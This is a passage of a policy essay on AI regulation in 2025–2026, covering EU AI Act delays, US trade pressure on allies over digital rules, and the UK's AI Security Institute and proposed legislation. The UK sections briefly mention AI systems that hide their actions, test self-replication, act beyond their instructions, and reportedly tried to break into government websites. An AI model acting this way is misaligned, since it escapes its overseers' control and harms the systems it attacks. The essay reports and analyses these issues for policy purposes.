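The weak point is the empirical question of how much rules affect trust. Europe's experience with privacy is discouraging. Lawmakers hoped that the GDPR would create a thriving European industry for privacy-protecting technology, but Meyers and de Streel note that this did not happen. According to Stanford HAI, generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, while most AI rules were still being debated or phased in. Companies do not seem to face much resistance from staff either. A survey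 by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur (2025) found that employees' acceptance of AI was a minor problem compared with legal uncertainty and shortages of time and skills.

Trust may matter more in hospitals or banks, where mistakes are serious and buyers are cautious. But the reply's general claim, that AI needs strict rules to spread, goes beyond the evidence. The fourth premise still fails, because safety rules can be worth having even if they do not increase adoption.

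### Uncertainty and missing standards

The competitiveness argument is most convincing for rules that companies cannot yet follow with confidence. The AI Act sets only general requirements for high-risk systems, including requirements on data quality and accuracy. European standards bodies were supposed to turn these into technical specifications, and a company that followed the specifications would be presumed to comply with the law. Without those specifications, a company that makes software for sorting job applications has to decide for itself which tests are sufficient, and risks a fine or an expensive redesign if a regulator later disagrees.

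The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the standards bodies were aiming to have key standards ready only towards the end of that year, according to Pinsent Masons. The Commission acknowledged the problem in its November 2025 proposal, which tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support, with a maximum delay of 16 months (Lewis Silkin, 2025).

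This version of the argument fits the survey evidence on legal uncertainty, and people can accept it without thinking the rules are too strict. It also avoids most of the difficulty with the fourth premise, because a duty companies do not know how to meet may protect people less than it appears. Meyers and de Streel reach a compatible conclusion from research on regulation in general. They favour ambitious goals, flexibility in how companies meet them, enough time to prepare, and official guidance that companies can safely rely on.

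But the argument justifies only a limited delay, not weakening the duties or postponing rules that already have guidance, such as those for general-purpose models. Repeated delays could even add to the uncertainty, since companies would not know whether to prepare for the next deadline or expect it to be postponed.

Draghi asked for more than this in September 2025. He wanted the EU to pause the high-risk rules "until we better understand the drawbacks", and to rely more on judging models after the fact, by their real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks. Such a pause has no clear end point, because it is hard to learn a rule's drawbacks before it applies to anyone.

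## What Washington asked of its allies

The competitiveness argument came mainly from Europeans worried about their own economy. In 2025 and 2026 the US government added its own demands. Most of these concerned taxes on digital services, competition rules for large platforms or the moderation of online content, although people often describe them as demands to loosen AI rules. US officials took only one major diplomatic step in this period that directly opposed an AI safety law, a letter to the European Commission in spring 2025.

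Pressure here means one government's attempt to get another to change a law, a tax or an enforcement decision. It can be persuasion, in which officials give reasons and leave the choice to the ally; a threat, in which they announce a penalty for refusing, such as a tariff; or a bargain, in which they offer something in return for agreement. Vance's speech in Paris was mostly persuasion, since he named no penalty. Threats and bargains are harder to tell apart when the US offers relief from a tariff it has only just imposed. The table classifies pressure by what officials offered or announced at the time.

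| Date | US step | Form | Subject | Ally's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Presidential memorandum | Threat | Digital taxes, platform rules, content moderation | No immediate change |
| Spring 2025 | Letter to the EU | Persuasion | AI code of practice and AI Act | Code came late; duties for general-purpose models began on time |
| June 2025 | End of trade talks with Canada | Threat | Digital services tax | Canada dropped the tax |
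| 21 August 2025 | EU-US joint statement | Bargain | Tariffs, "digital trade barriers" | EU ruled out network usage fees |
| 25 August 2025 | Threat of tariffs and chip export limits | Threat | Digital taxes and platform rules | EU defended its rules |
| September–October 2025 | Technology agreements with the UK, Japan and South Korea | Bargain | Cooperation on AI and other technologies | All three signed |
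| Autumn 2025 | Trade deal with South Korea | Bargain | Digital services policy | South Korea promised not to discriminate |
| December 2025 | Suspension of the UK technology agreement | Threat, carried out | Digital tax, online safety, food standards | UK kept its rules |
| December 2025 | Threat to European service companies; visa bans | Threat, partly carried out | Platform rules and content moderation | EU defended its rules |
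| April–June 2026 | Tariff threats of up to 100% | Threat | Digital services taxes | EU refused; UK offered to discuss its tax |
| July 2026 | Announcement of a trade investigation into the EU | Threat | Fines on US technology companies | EU offered talks but kept its rules |

### The memorandum of February 2025

In the month of the Paris summit, President Trump signed the White House memorandum *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines* (2025), which set the terms for most of what followed. In it, he promised tariffs and other measures against any government whose taxes, fines or rules were discriminatory, disproportionate or designed to transfer money or intellectual property from American companies.

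Trump's main target was the digital services tax, a levy on the revenue that large internet companies earn from a country's users. Britain's is 2% and covers search engines, social media and online marketplaces. It applies only to companies with more than £500 million in revenue worldwide and £25 million from British users, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026). Trump told the US Trade Representative (USTR), the official in charge of trade negotiations, to decide whether to reopen investigations into such taxes in the UK, France, Austria, Italy, Spain and Turkey. He also told the USTR to consider action against Canada's tax. Other officials would examine whether British or EU rules led American companies to moderate content in ways that undermined free speech.

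The memorandum does not mention AI, but it covers any regulation that "could inhibit the growth or intended operation of United States companies", which could include an AI law. A European official drafting AI rules had some reason to worry. But the investigations Trump asked for concerned taxes and online speech.

### The letter against the EU's AI code

In spring 2025, the US diplomatic mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments about the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary code that gives companies a recognised way to meet their duties under the AI Act. According to Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025), the mission called the draft excessively burdensome and opposed its adoption in that form. It also asked the EU to pause the phased introduction of the whole AI Act unless Europe dealt with the American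 objections.

The letter is not public, and Bloomberg relied on people familiar with it. None of the reported passages mentions a penalty, and the US offered the help of its technical experts, according to the business news site PYMNTS. The letter was therefore an attempt to persuade, although its readers knew that two months earlier Trump had promised tariffs in response to burdensome rules. At least one leading AI scientist thought the code's drafters should treat the letter as helpful suggestions, the regulatory news service MLex reported in *US critique of EU's AI code of practice is helpful*.

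The Commission said it would not back down, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*, but it missed the planned publication date of 2 May. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of 'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice'* described an intense lobbying campaign by large technology companies as well as the American criticism. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) noted that the duties the code explains began to apply in August 2025 as planned.

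American companies had meanwhile stayed involved in drafting the code. An EU official said in May that their attitude to it did not seem to have changed (Kroet 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*). Google later signed it. A company that wants to sell in Europe has a stronger interest in shaping a rule than in boycotting it, so the US government's position did not fully match that of the companies it was defending.

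### Canada's digital tax

Trump got much more from Canada. In late June 2025 he ended all trade talks over the country's digital services tax. On 29 June, Canada announced that it would drop the tax (Canadian Press, *Canada rescinds digital services tax to resume negotiations with U.S*, 2025). It had been due to start collecting the tax the next day.

Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025) gives the trade talks as the reason for dropping the tax. Ministers did not claim to have changed their minds about the tax itself. Canada gave up a tax that was already law, and in return negotiations resumed, with a new target of a deal by 21 July. Canada had no AI law at the time and gave up no AI rules.

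### What the EU conceded in August 2025

On 21 August 2025 the EU and the US published the terms of a trade deal in the *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (European Commission, 2025). The EU intended to abolish its tariffs on American industrial goods, while the US would generally charge 15% on European ones. The two sides also promised to "address unjustified digital trade barriers", without defining them. The EU made one specific concession on these barriers, ruling out network usage fees, which telecoms operators want to charge companies that send large amounts of data over their networks. Both sides ruled out customs duties on electronic transmissions.

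AI comes up only as something to buy and protect. The EU intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt security requirements in line with those of the US, to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern".

The statement does not mention the AI Act, the Digital Services Act or the Digital Markets Act, though it does name other European laws. The EU promised more flexibility on its carbon border levy, work on American concerns about its deforestation law, and a proposal to change civil liability in a law on companies' supply chains. The omissions are significant because when the US had won a concession on regulation, the negotiators generally wrote it down. PYMNTS's *EU Tech Regs Survive, For Now, in Trade Agreement With US* (2025) counted the omission of platform rules as a European win, since the US had pressed hard for changes.

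The win was short-lived, because four days later Trump told all countries with digital taxes or similar rules that unless they removed them, he would impose "substantial additional Tariffs" and restrict exports of American technology and chips (Washington Examiner, *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes*). The EU had just agreed to buy those chips. His threat covered digital taxes, digital services laws and digital markets rules (Butler 2025, *Trump threatens tariffs on nations imposing digital taxes on US tech*).

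Trump's August 2025 chip threat is relevant to the access argument, the fear that a country regulating alone would lose the best foreign models. The threat showed that the US might withhold technology from allies, and in 2026 the US did put an export control on a frontier model. But Trump tied the threat to taxes and platform rules, so a country could have dropped all its AI safety rules and still faced it.

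### The technology agreements

In September 2025 the UK and the US signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, an informal memorandum of understanding. According to Kirkwood, it covers joint AI research, exports of AI models and data centres, and cooperation on nuclear energy and quantum technology. The two countries also planned to align their AI policies and develop standards together. American companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Google announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside the deal, mostly in AI infrastructure. The US signed similar agreements with Japan and South Korea in late October.

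These agreements came closest to a bargain over AI policy. Governments that wanted growth could get investment and research ties by staying close to the American approach. That gave them a reason not to write strict rules, but the UK had no AI law to give up, and Japan's law was meant to promote the technology.

The British agreement also shows how easily the US could withdraw such benefits. In December 2025 the US suspended the AI deal over disputes about other policies. It objected to Britain's digital services tax, online safety law and food standards, according to a New York Times report cited in ARY News' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain*. Xinhua's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025), citing the Financial Times and Reuters, also lists rules on industrial goods. British ministers insisted that they would not negotiate away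 digital regulation or the tax.

The US had long objected to the tax. When the two countries announced a tariff deal in May 2025, USTR's *Fact Sheet* said the US was "disappointed" that Britain would not fully deal with the tax. Talks on the technology agreement resumed in February 2026, but Kirkwood writes that in October the two sides were still stuck on the tax and online safety, and that companies had abandoned some of the promised investments.

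South Korea committed in a separate trade deal to ensuring that American companies would not face discrimination in digital services policy, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington technology policy think tank. The promise covers online services in general. An AI law that put the same duties on Samsung and Google would not obviously break it, though the US could invoke it against a duty that fell only on foreign companies.

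### Pressure on Europe from December 2025

On 16 December 2025, after the EU had fined Apple, Meta and X, the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists the French AI developer Mistral AI among the companies named. Mistral therefore risked being penalised for European policy on American platforms. The EU's trade chief, Maroš Šefčovič, had said the day before that the bloc would "protect our tech sovereignty".

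A week later the US State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and the others worked for organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. The department accused them of pushing American platforms to censor Americans. Breton had overseen the AI Act, but the complaint against him concerned the Digital Services Act.

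In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed in 2025 under an emergency powers law, removing his quickest way to impose tariffs. The administration turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against unfair practices but requires an investigation first. In March it opened two sets of investigations, into manufacturing overcapacity and forced labour (Wiley Rein, *Administration Announces New Section 301 Investigations Into Structural Excess Capacity*, 2026). The overcapacity investigations led in November to proposed tariffs on 14 economies, including the EU, Japan and South Korea (Stan, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU*, 2026). These cases gave countries more to lose in any dispute with the US, but they had nothing to do with digital rules.

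Trump kept up the campaign against digital taxes separately. In April he threatened Britain with a "big tariff", according to Lacey (2026), in *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*, an article for a campaign group that supports the tax. In June, a day after the EU ratified its trade deal with the US, he raised the threat to a 100% tariff on any country with such a tax. The EU refused to change its position, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*. Britain signalled in August that it might reconsider its tax, according to Ventura (2026), in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*. But it would replace the tax only once a global solution was in place, according to a Politico report that Kirkwood cites.

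The sharpest dispute of the summer was over competition law. On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services in search and in its app store. The next day Trump announced a trade investigation into the EU's treatment of American technology companies and predicted that the fines would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). The Commission welcomed talks but said it would preserve its regulatory "autonomy" (Euronews, 2026). Three days after Trump's announcement, the USTR's official list of investigations still did not include the case (Brandsit, 2026, *The dispute over Google could trigger another trade war*).

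### Whether the rules discriminate against American companies

The US defended all this as a response to discrimination. Trump wrote in his memorandum that foreign governments regulated American companies more heavily than their own, and that foreign officials openly admitted that digital taxes were designed to "plunder" American companies. He later said that digital taxes and rules gave Chinese companies "a complete pass". After the Google fine, the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026) that two other recent EU actions against the company amounted to "de facto forced technology transfer".

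The charge has some merit against digital taxes. Their revenue thresholds exempt most domestic companies, and most of the businesses large enough to owe them are American. The claim about China is wrong for the EU, which in September 2023 designated ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, as one of the "gatekeepers" that its Digital Markets Act regulates.

Canada and the UK responded by defending the purpose of their taxes. The Canadian finance department said that many large technology companies might otherwise pay no tax on revenue from Canadians, and that it had always preferred an international agreement. The Commission instead invoked the EU's "sovereign right" to regulate economic activity on its territory, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US* (2025). This did not address the charge of unfairness, because a government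 can have the right to regulate and still treat foreign companies unfairly.

The accusation of discrimination is much weaker for AI safety rules. The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models depend on what a model can do and how much computing power its training took, and they apply to Mistral AI as well as to OpenAI. They fall mostly on American companies because those companies build most of the leading models. To show discrimination, the US would need an example of a comparable European model that escaped the duties. A better American objection is that a government with few AI developers of its own bears little of the cost of regulating them and may therefore regulate too much. That would be a reason to consult the US, but it does not make the rules discriminatory.

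### A test for influence

An ally that loosened an AI rule after an American demand may have done so for its own reasons. A decision is reasonable evidence of US influence on AI policy if it meets four conditions:

1. The ally changed an AI rule.
2. It did so after the US demand.
3. The change went in the direction the US wanted.
4. The ally had not already planned it.

Canada's decision on its digital tax meets every condition except the first. US pressure succeeded there, with a specific demand, a large cost and a reversal within days. No ally changed an AI rule in 2025 or 2026 so clearly in response to US pressure.

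The EU's code of practice does poorly on the test. Its content did move in a direction the US would have liked, at least according to Google, which wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's "innovation and economic goals" than the starting point had. But in March 2025, a month before news of the American letter, lawmakers who had helped to write the AI Act already feared that the EU was watering down its rules, Fortune (2025) reported. They blamed company lobbying as well as the Trump administration.

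The drafters had also planned from the start to revise the code several times, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) blame the privileged access that the Commission gave a few leading American companies. These companies could have obtained most of the changes without their government's help.

The delay of the AI Act's high-risk duties meets the conditions more convincingly. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, about seven months after the US had asked for a pause. Virkkunen had promised simpler rules in Paris before the letter, but had not said which duties the EU would postpone. However, the delay only half meets the third condition. The US wanted the whole Act paused and complained most about the code for general-purpose models, but the EU kept the duties for those models on schedule and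 delayed the high-risk duties instead. The missing technical standards also gave the Commission a reason to wait that was unrelated to the US.

The test can also miss influence. If a government quietly decides not to propose an AI law because it expects trouble with Washington, no rule changes and there is nothing to compare. This matters most for Britain, which promised legislation in 2024 and was negotiating with the US over tariffs and technology for much of the following two years.

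## From "safety" to "security": the UK

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute continued its research on severe risks, and the only work it clearly dropped was on bias, though the new name looked like a retreat from AI safety because the UK had just refused to sign the summit declaration. The government's failure to introduce the AI law it had promised in 2024 mattered more, because it left the institute dependent on companies' goodwill for access to their models.

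### What the two words cover

AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from AI, whatever the cause, including malicious users, design mistakes, biased training data and systems that escape human control. AI security is narrower and concerns hostile acts, in which people use AI to attack others or attack AI systems themselves, for instance by stealing a model.

Safety and security overlap when someone asks a model for help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Software that unfairly marks down women's job applications is a safety problem in the broad sense but hardly a security one, because there is no attacker.

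Loss of control is an awkward fit for "security" because it involves no human enemy. Yet an AI system that hides what it is doing may have to be contained and monitored much like an intruder. So a government can keep this risk under the heading of security or quietly drop it, and the name alone is not enough to tell which it has done.

The table compares these risks with the institute's work before and after the renaming.

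| Risk | Safety | Security | Institute before February 2025 | Institute afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical or biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Tests | Priority |
| Help with cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Tests | Priority |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse images | Yes | Yes | No dedicated team | New criminal misuse team |
| Loss of control | Yes | Disputed | Tests of AI agents | More tests and research funding |
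| Manipulation and other social harm | Yes | Partly | Part of the founding plan | Some research |
| Bias | Yes | No | Part of the founding plan; some tests | Outside the remit |
| Accidents in ordinary use, such as a wrong diagnosis | Yes | No | Not a priority | Not a priority |

### What Kyle announced

Kyle renamed the institute at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on serious risks "with security implications", such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would also assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory,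 part of the Ministry of Defence.

On the same day, Kyle announced an agreement with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tests. The government's new Sovereign AI unit handled the deal. The two sides would share ideas for using AI in public services and science, and Anthropic would explore how its assistant, Claude, could help government agencies. Ministers wanted to raise productivity through similar agreements with other leading companies.

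Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects against discrimination by AI, and the department's work on AI assurance, or methods of checking that systems are trustworthy. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed".

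Kyle's letter also covered a risk he had left out in Munich. Citing the International AI Safety Report, he warned that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He repeated this in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), and called the institute critical to dealing with such risks. Loss of control therefore stayed within the institute's remit, although the Munich announcement could reasonably be read as dropping it.

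### Whether the institute's work changed

Kyle described the change in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In Munich he spoke of a "renewed focus" but also said that the institute's work "won't change". He later told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the institute's staff had "always focussed on". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said it had focused on security from the start.

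The institute's later work on severe risks supports them. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, which tests for the skills an AI agent would need to copy itself to new computers without human help. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December covered loss of control, biology, cyberattacks and the use of chatbots for emotional support. Much of this work goes beyond security in the narrow sense.

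The claim that nothing changed is wrong about bias. The institute's founding paper listed biased outputs among the effects it would test, and in early 2024 the institute reported on racial stereotypes in image generators. Bias was a small part of its work, which may be what Kyle meant, but he did rule that work out.

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a statement to Parliament, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the institute had more than 100 technical specialists by October 2026. The 2024 estimates of staff and budget are too rough for an exact comparison, but a team of that size makes it unlikely that ministers cut the institute back after renaming it.

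### The case for and against a narrower remit

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of large technology companies, objected mainly to the defence partnership. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), argued that using frontier models in defence could weaken national security, because the models are vulnerable to cyberattack and adversaries can extract sensitive training data from them. Khlaaf feared that superficial tests would give these systems "a clean chit before they are ready", and wanted evaluators to be independent of partnerships with industry.

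The deal with Anthropic makes that last demand harder to dismiss. A separate unit handled the deal, but the same government was testing the company's models and hoping its products would help the economy grow. That gives ministers a reason to want the models to do well in tests, though it does not show that any test was lenient.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who had also questioned the refusal to sign in Paris, was more concerned about the exclusion of bias. He thought it could leave many harms to people and society unaddressed.

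There is still a good case for a narrower remit. Testing whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen takes rare specialists and sometimes classified information, which a government institute can bring together more easily than a university. Bias depends heavily on how an employer or police force uses a system, so equality and data protection regulators can examine it closer to where the harm occurs.

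Judging what AI systems say about politics would also have drawn the institute into a dispute with Washington. On the day of the renaming, Vance used his own speech in Munich to accuse Britain and other European countries of restricting free speech. That may help explain why Kyle mentioned freedom of speech, which had never been one of the institute's main subjects.

But narrowing the institute's remit is defensible only if somebody else takes on the work it gives up. A year and a half later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that this was not happening. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), described the law on AI as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. The committee had heard about systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and about others that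 flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause. It thought the government had focused on AI's benefits for growth, although the government had also taken important steps to reduce some risks, especially to national security.

### The growth plan and the missing bill

The government had published its main growth policy, the AI Opportunities Action Plan, in January 2025. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped organise the Bletchley summit, wrote the plan. He made 50 recommendations, including a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity for AI research by 2030 and "AI growth zones", where data centres would get planning approval and electricity faster. He also wanted regulators to do more to promote innovation, but recommended that the government keep supporting and expanding the safety institute.

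The plan therefore put growth first without requiring ministers to give up testing. When Kyle defended the new name, he told Parliament that none of the plan's benefits would be possible unless the country could reduce the risks.

In July 2024 the government promised an AI bill for developers of the most powerful models. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. In June it reported that Kyle now wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright and take at least another year. A committee of MPs found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI by November 2026.

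Adding copyright made the bill much harder to pass, because musicians, publishers and AI companies were already fighting over the issue. A short bill on testing could have gone ahead without settling that dispute.

The missing bill is better evidence of a turn from safety to growth than the institute's new name. Ministers left the institute without the legal basis they had planned for it in 2024, though they repealed nothing.

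### New measures under Andy Burnham

By September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's government was under growing pressure to act. AI agents from American companies had reportedly tried to break into government websites in Australia, the United States and Canada (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

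More than 70 MPs and peers also asked Burnham to support the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, a hypothetical form of AI that would surpass human abilities. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Ministers were considering a more limited step, a power to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026).

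At the Labour Party conference, Narayan claimed Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

Narayan's legal argument is weak. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said that Narayan was overstating the position. Developers may train a model on material they own or have licensed. If they use other people's work without permission, the owners can sue them, but such use is unlikely to be a crime. Breese also describes Getty Images' lawsuit against the AI company Stability AI over its use of photographs. Getty dropped its claim about training because there was no evidence that it took place in the UK.

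A more serious problem, as the Getty case suggests, is that British limits on training don't apply to models that companies train in the US or China and then offer to British users. Narayan's other reason, the shortage of computing power, would also weaken if the government's own Action Plan succeeded.

Narayan was arguing against a ban on superintelligence, however, and did not rule out other laws. On 12 October he said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). His statement to Parliament that day covered five main areas:

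- **Testing:** The AI Security Institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers had worked with developers and the US government to keep its access to models before release.
- **Government software:** Two pilot programmes had used AI to find and fix 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 departments. The government would extend this work urgently.
- **Incidents:** Officials were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm.
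- **Essential services:** Ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with loss of control and to have near misses reported.
- **Verification:** The government would explore how British expertise in hardware could help to check developers' claims about their systems.

Only the first two were in operation, and the others were still being planned. But the priorities had changed since Munich. Narayan treated agents that "act beyond their instructions" as something the state must prepare for, and said it could not rely on companies alone to assess such risks. He also told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. Sixteen companies had promised much the same in Seoul, but British law still did not require it.

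### A clause in the cyber bill

Within a week, ministers followed up one of these plans by tabling an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October. The bill reforms Britain's 2018 rules on the security of networks and information systems, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. It is meant to protect essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. The amendment aims to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

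*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical article, describes a much more powerful clause. If an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, even if it was based abroad. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems or order it to run tests, and impose sanctions if it refused.

These accounts are compatible, since ministers described the aim of the clause and Smith described the powers it would create. The reach of those powers will depend largely on the secondary legislation. If Smith is right, Britain would gain a legal power to examine some frontier models without passing an AI bill. But the power would depend on whether an essential service used the model, so a model used only by consumers might not be covered.

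Smith objected that the government had introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments, which left Parliament little time to examine it. That is a fair complaint, given how broad the powers are. Smith also argued that regulation was already limiting Britain's access to new models, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU.

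The British figure is poor evidence against an AI safety law, because the UK did not have one. The delays are probably due to other laws, such as those on privacy, or to the companies' own commercial plans. A new safety law could still add to the delays, but these figures cannot show by how much.

The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was still going through Parliament four days later, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

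### The ten gaps

A committee of MPs concluded that Britain needed much broader legislation. Its inquiry opened on 13 October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. The MPs then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

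Five weeks later, on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee praised the AI Security Institute but wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute sees a model before release, or that anyone acts if the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

The committee found ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. The table compares them with what Narayan had announced on 12 October.

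| Gap | Step announced on 12 October |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk thresholds | None |
| No legal power to gain access to models | Continued voluntary access |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Plan to explore verification |
| Too few controls on training, containment and companies' internal use of models | None |
| No duty to provide evidence of safety before release | Voluntary testing |
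| No mandatory incident reporting | Reporting of near misses under consideration |
| No power to restrict or halt a model's deployment | None |
| Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | None |
| Inadequate liability and redress | None |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | None |

The first gap goes back to Seoul, where ministers had hoped to propose risk thresholds by early 2025. The eighth mainly concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall every copy of a published model, so safeguards have to come before release.

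The lack of powers over access and deployment matters most for the institute. In September, ministers were considering a power to restrict access, but Narayan did not mention it in his October statement.

The members recommended steps to close each gap and thought that five approaches might be necessary together:

- targeted laws against known risks;
- a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm;
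- digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights a company violates;
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm;
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety.

They also wanted the government to publish a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together.

A duty to prevent harm could go furthest, because it could make developers look for dangers that no specific rule covers. But it could also create the same uncertainty as the EU's high-risk rules, so Parliament would have to define acceptable risk before it imposed the duty, or at the same time.

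The committee presented its proposals as a policy for growth. Using OECD estimates, it calculated that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. These figures are based on the top of the OECD's range, an extra 1.3 percentage points of productivity growth a year. The bottom of the range, 0.4 points, gives about £12 billion a year and roughly £120 billion after ten years.

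The members argued that people must trust AI before the country can enjoy these gains, and that recent incidents with AI agents had damaged that trust. Europe's experience with privacy law gives some reason to doubt that stricter rules would restore trust, but most of the proposals do not depend on the argument about trust.

The committee also asked for evidence on a global convention in 2027, when the UK will hold the G20 presidency. Burnham had already promised to use the presidency to put AI "centre stage" and develop a "new global code".

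## Delaying rules without repealing them: the EU AI Act

Unlike Britain, the EU had an AI law to loosen. Between February 2025 and July 2026, it abandoned a related proposal on liability, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months and weakened several smaller duties. It repealed almost nothing and added two new bans. However, the delay could permanently exempt some products, because a system that reaches the market before the new deadline may never have to comply.

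### Four ways to loosen a rule

People used the word "pause" for decisions with different effects. Withdrawing a proposal leaves existing law as it was. Postponing the date a duty takes effect keeps the duty in law but gives companies more time to comply. Narrowing a duty reduces the number of companies it covers or what they must do. Repealing a duty removes it, and restoring it requires a new law.

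| Act | What the EU did |
|---|---|
| Withdrawing a proposal | Gave up the AI Liability Directive |
| Postponing a date | Delayed the high-risk duties and some smaller deadlines |
| Narrowing a duty | Asked less of companies on staff training, registration and paperwork |
| Repealing a duty | Ended the Act's direct requirements for machinery, but ordered equivalent ones in machinery law |

### The liability proposal

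The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people who sue over harm caused by AI. Claimants often struggle to prove their case because the evidence is inside a company's software. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) describes two measures in the proposal. A court could have ordered a company to disclose technical documents once a claim looked plausible. If the claimant proved the rest of the case, including fault and damage, the court would also have presumed that the fault caused the harm unless the company showed otherwise.

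On 11 February 2025, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its annual work programme because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". According to Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025), the European Parliament had only just started work on the proposal, opening a six-week consultation on 3 February. Kroet (2025) reported that Axel Voss, who led that work, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake".

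Vance gave his Paris speech on the same day, but the Commission can hardly have written a yearly programme in response. According to Verfassungsblog, American opposition may have played a part, but the proposal's prospects were already poor before the summit.

The withdrawal hurt potential victims more than it helped companies. The EU's revised product liability law covers software, but only for personal injury, damaged property and lost data. A job applicant whom a hiring tool unfairly rejects suffers none of these and has to rely on national law, where the proposal's easier rules of evidence could have helped. Even these might have made little difference, because the proposal excluded damage caused by a human assessment when the AI system had only given advice. An employer could therefore have argued that a recruiter made the final decision.

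### Who asked for a pause, and why

In June 2025, support grew for the "stop-the-clock" campaign to postpone AI Act duties that did not yet apply. By then, the code of practice for general-purpose models and the technical standards for high-risk systems were both overdue.

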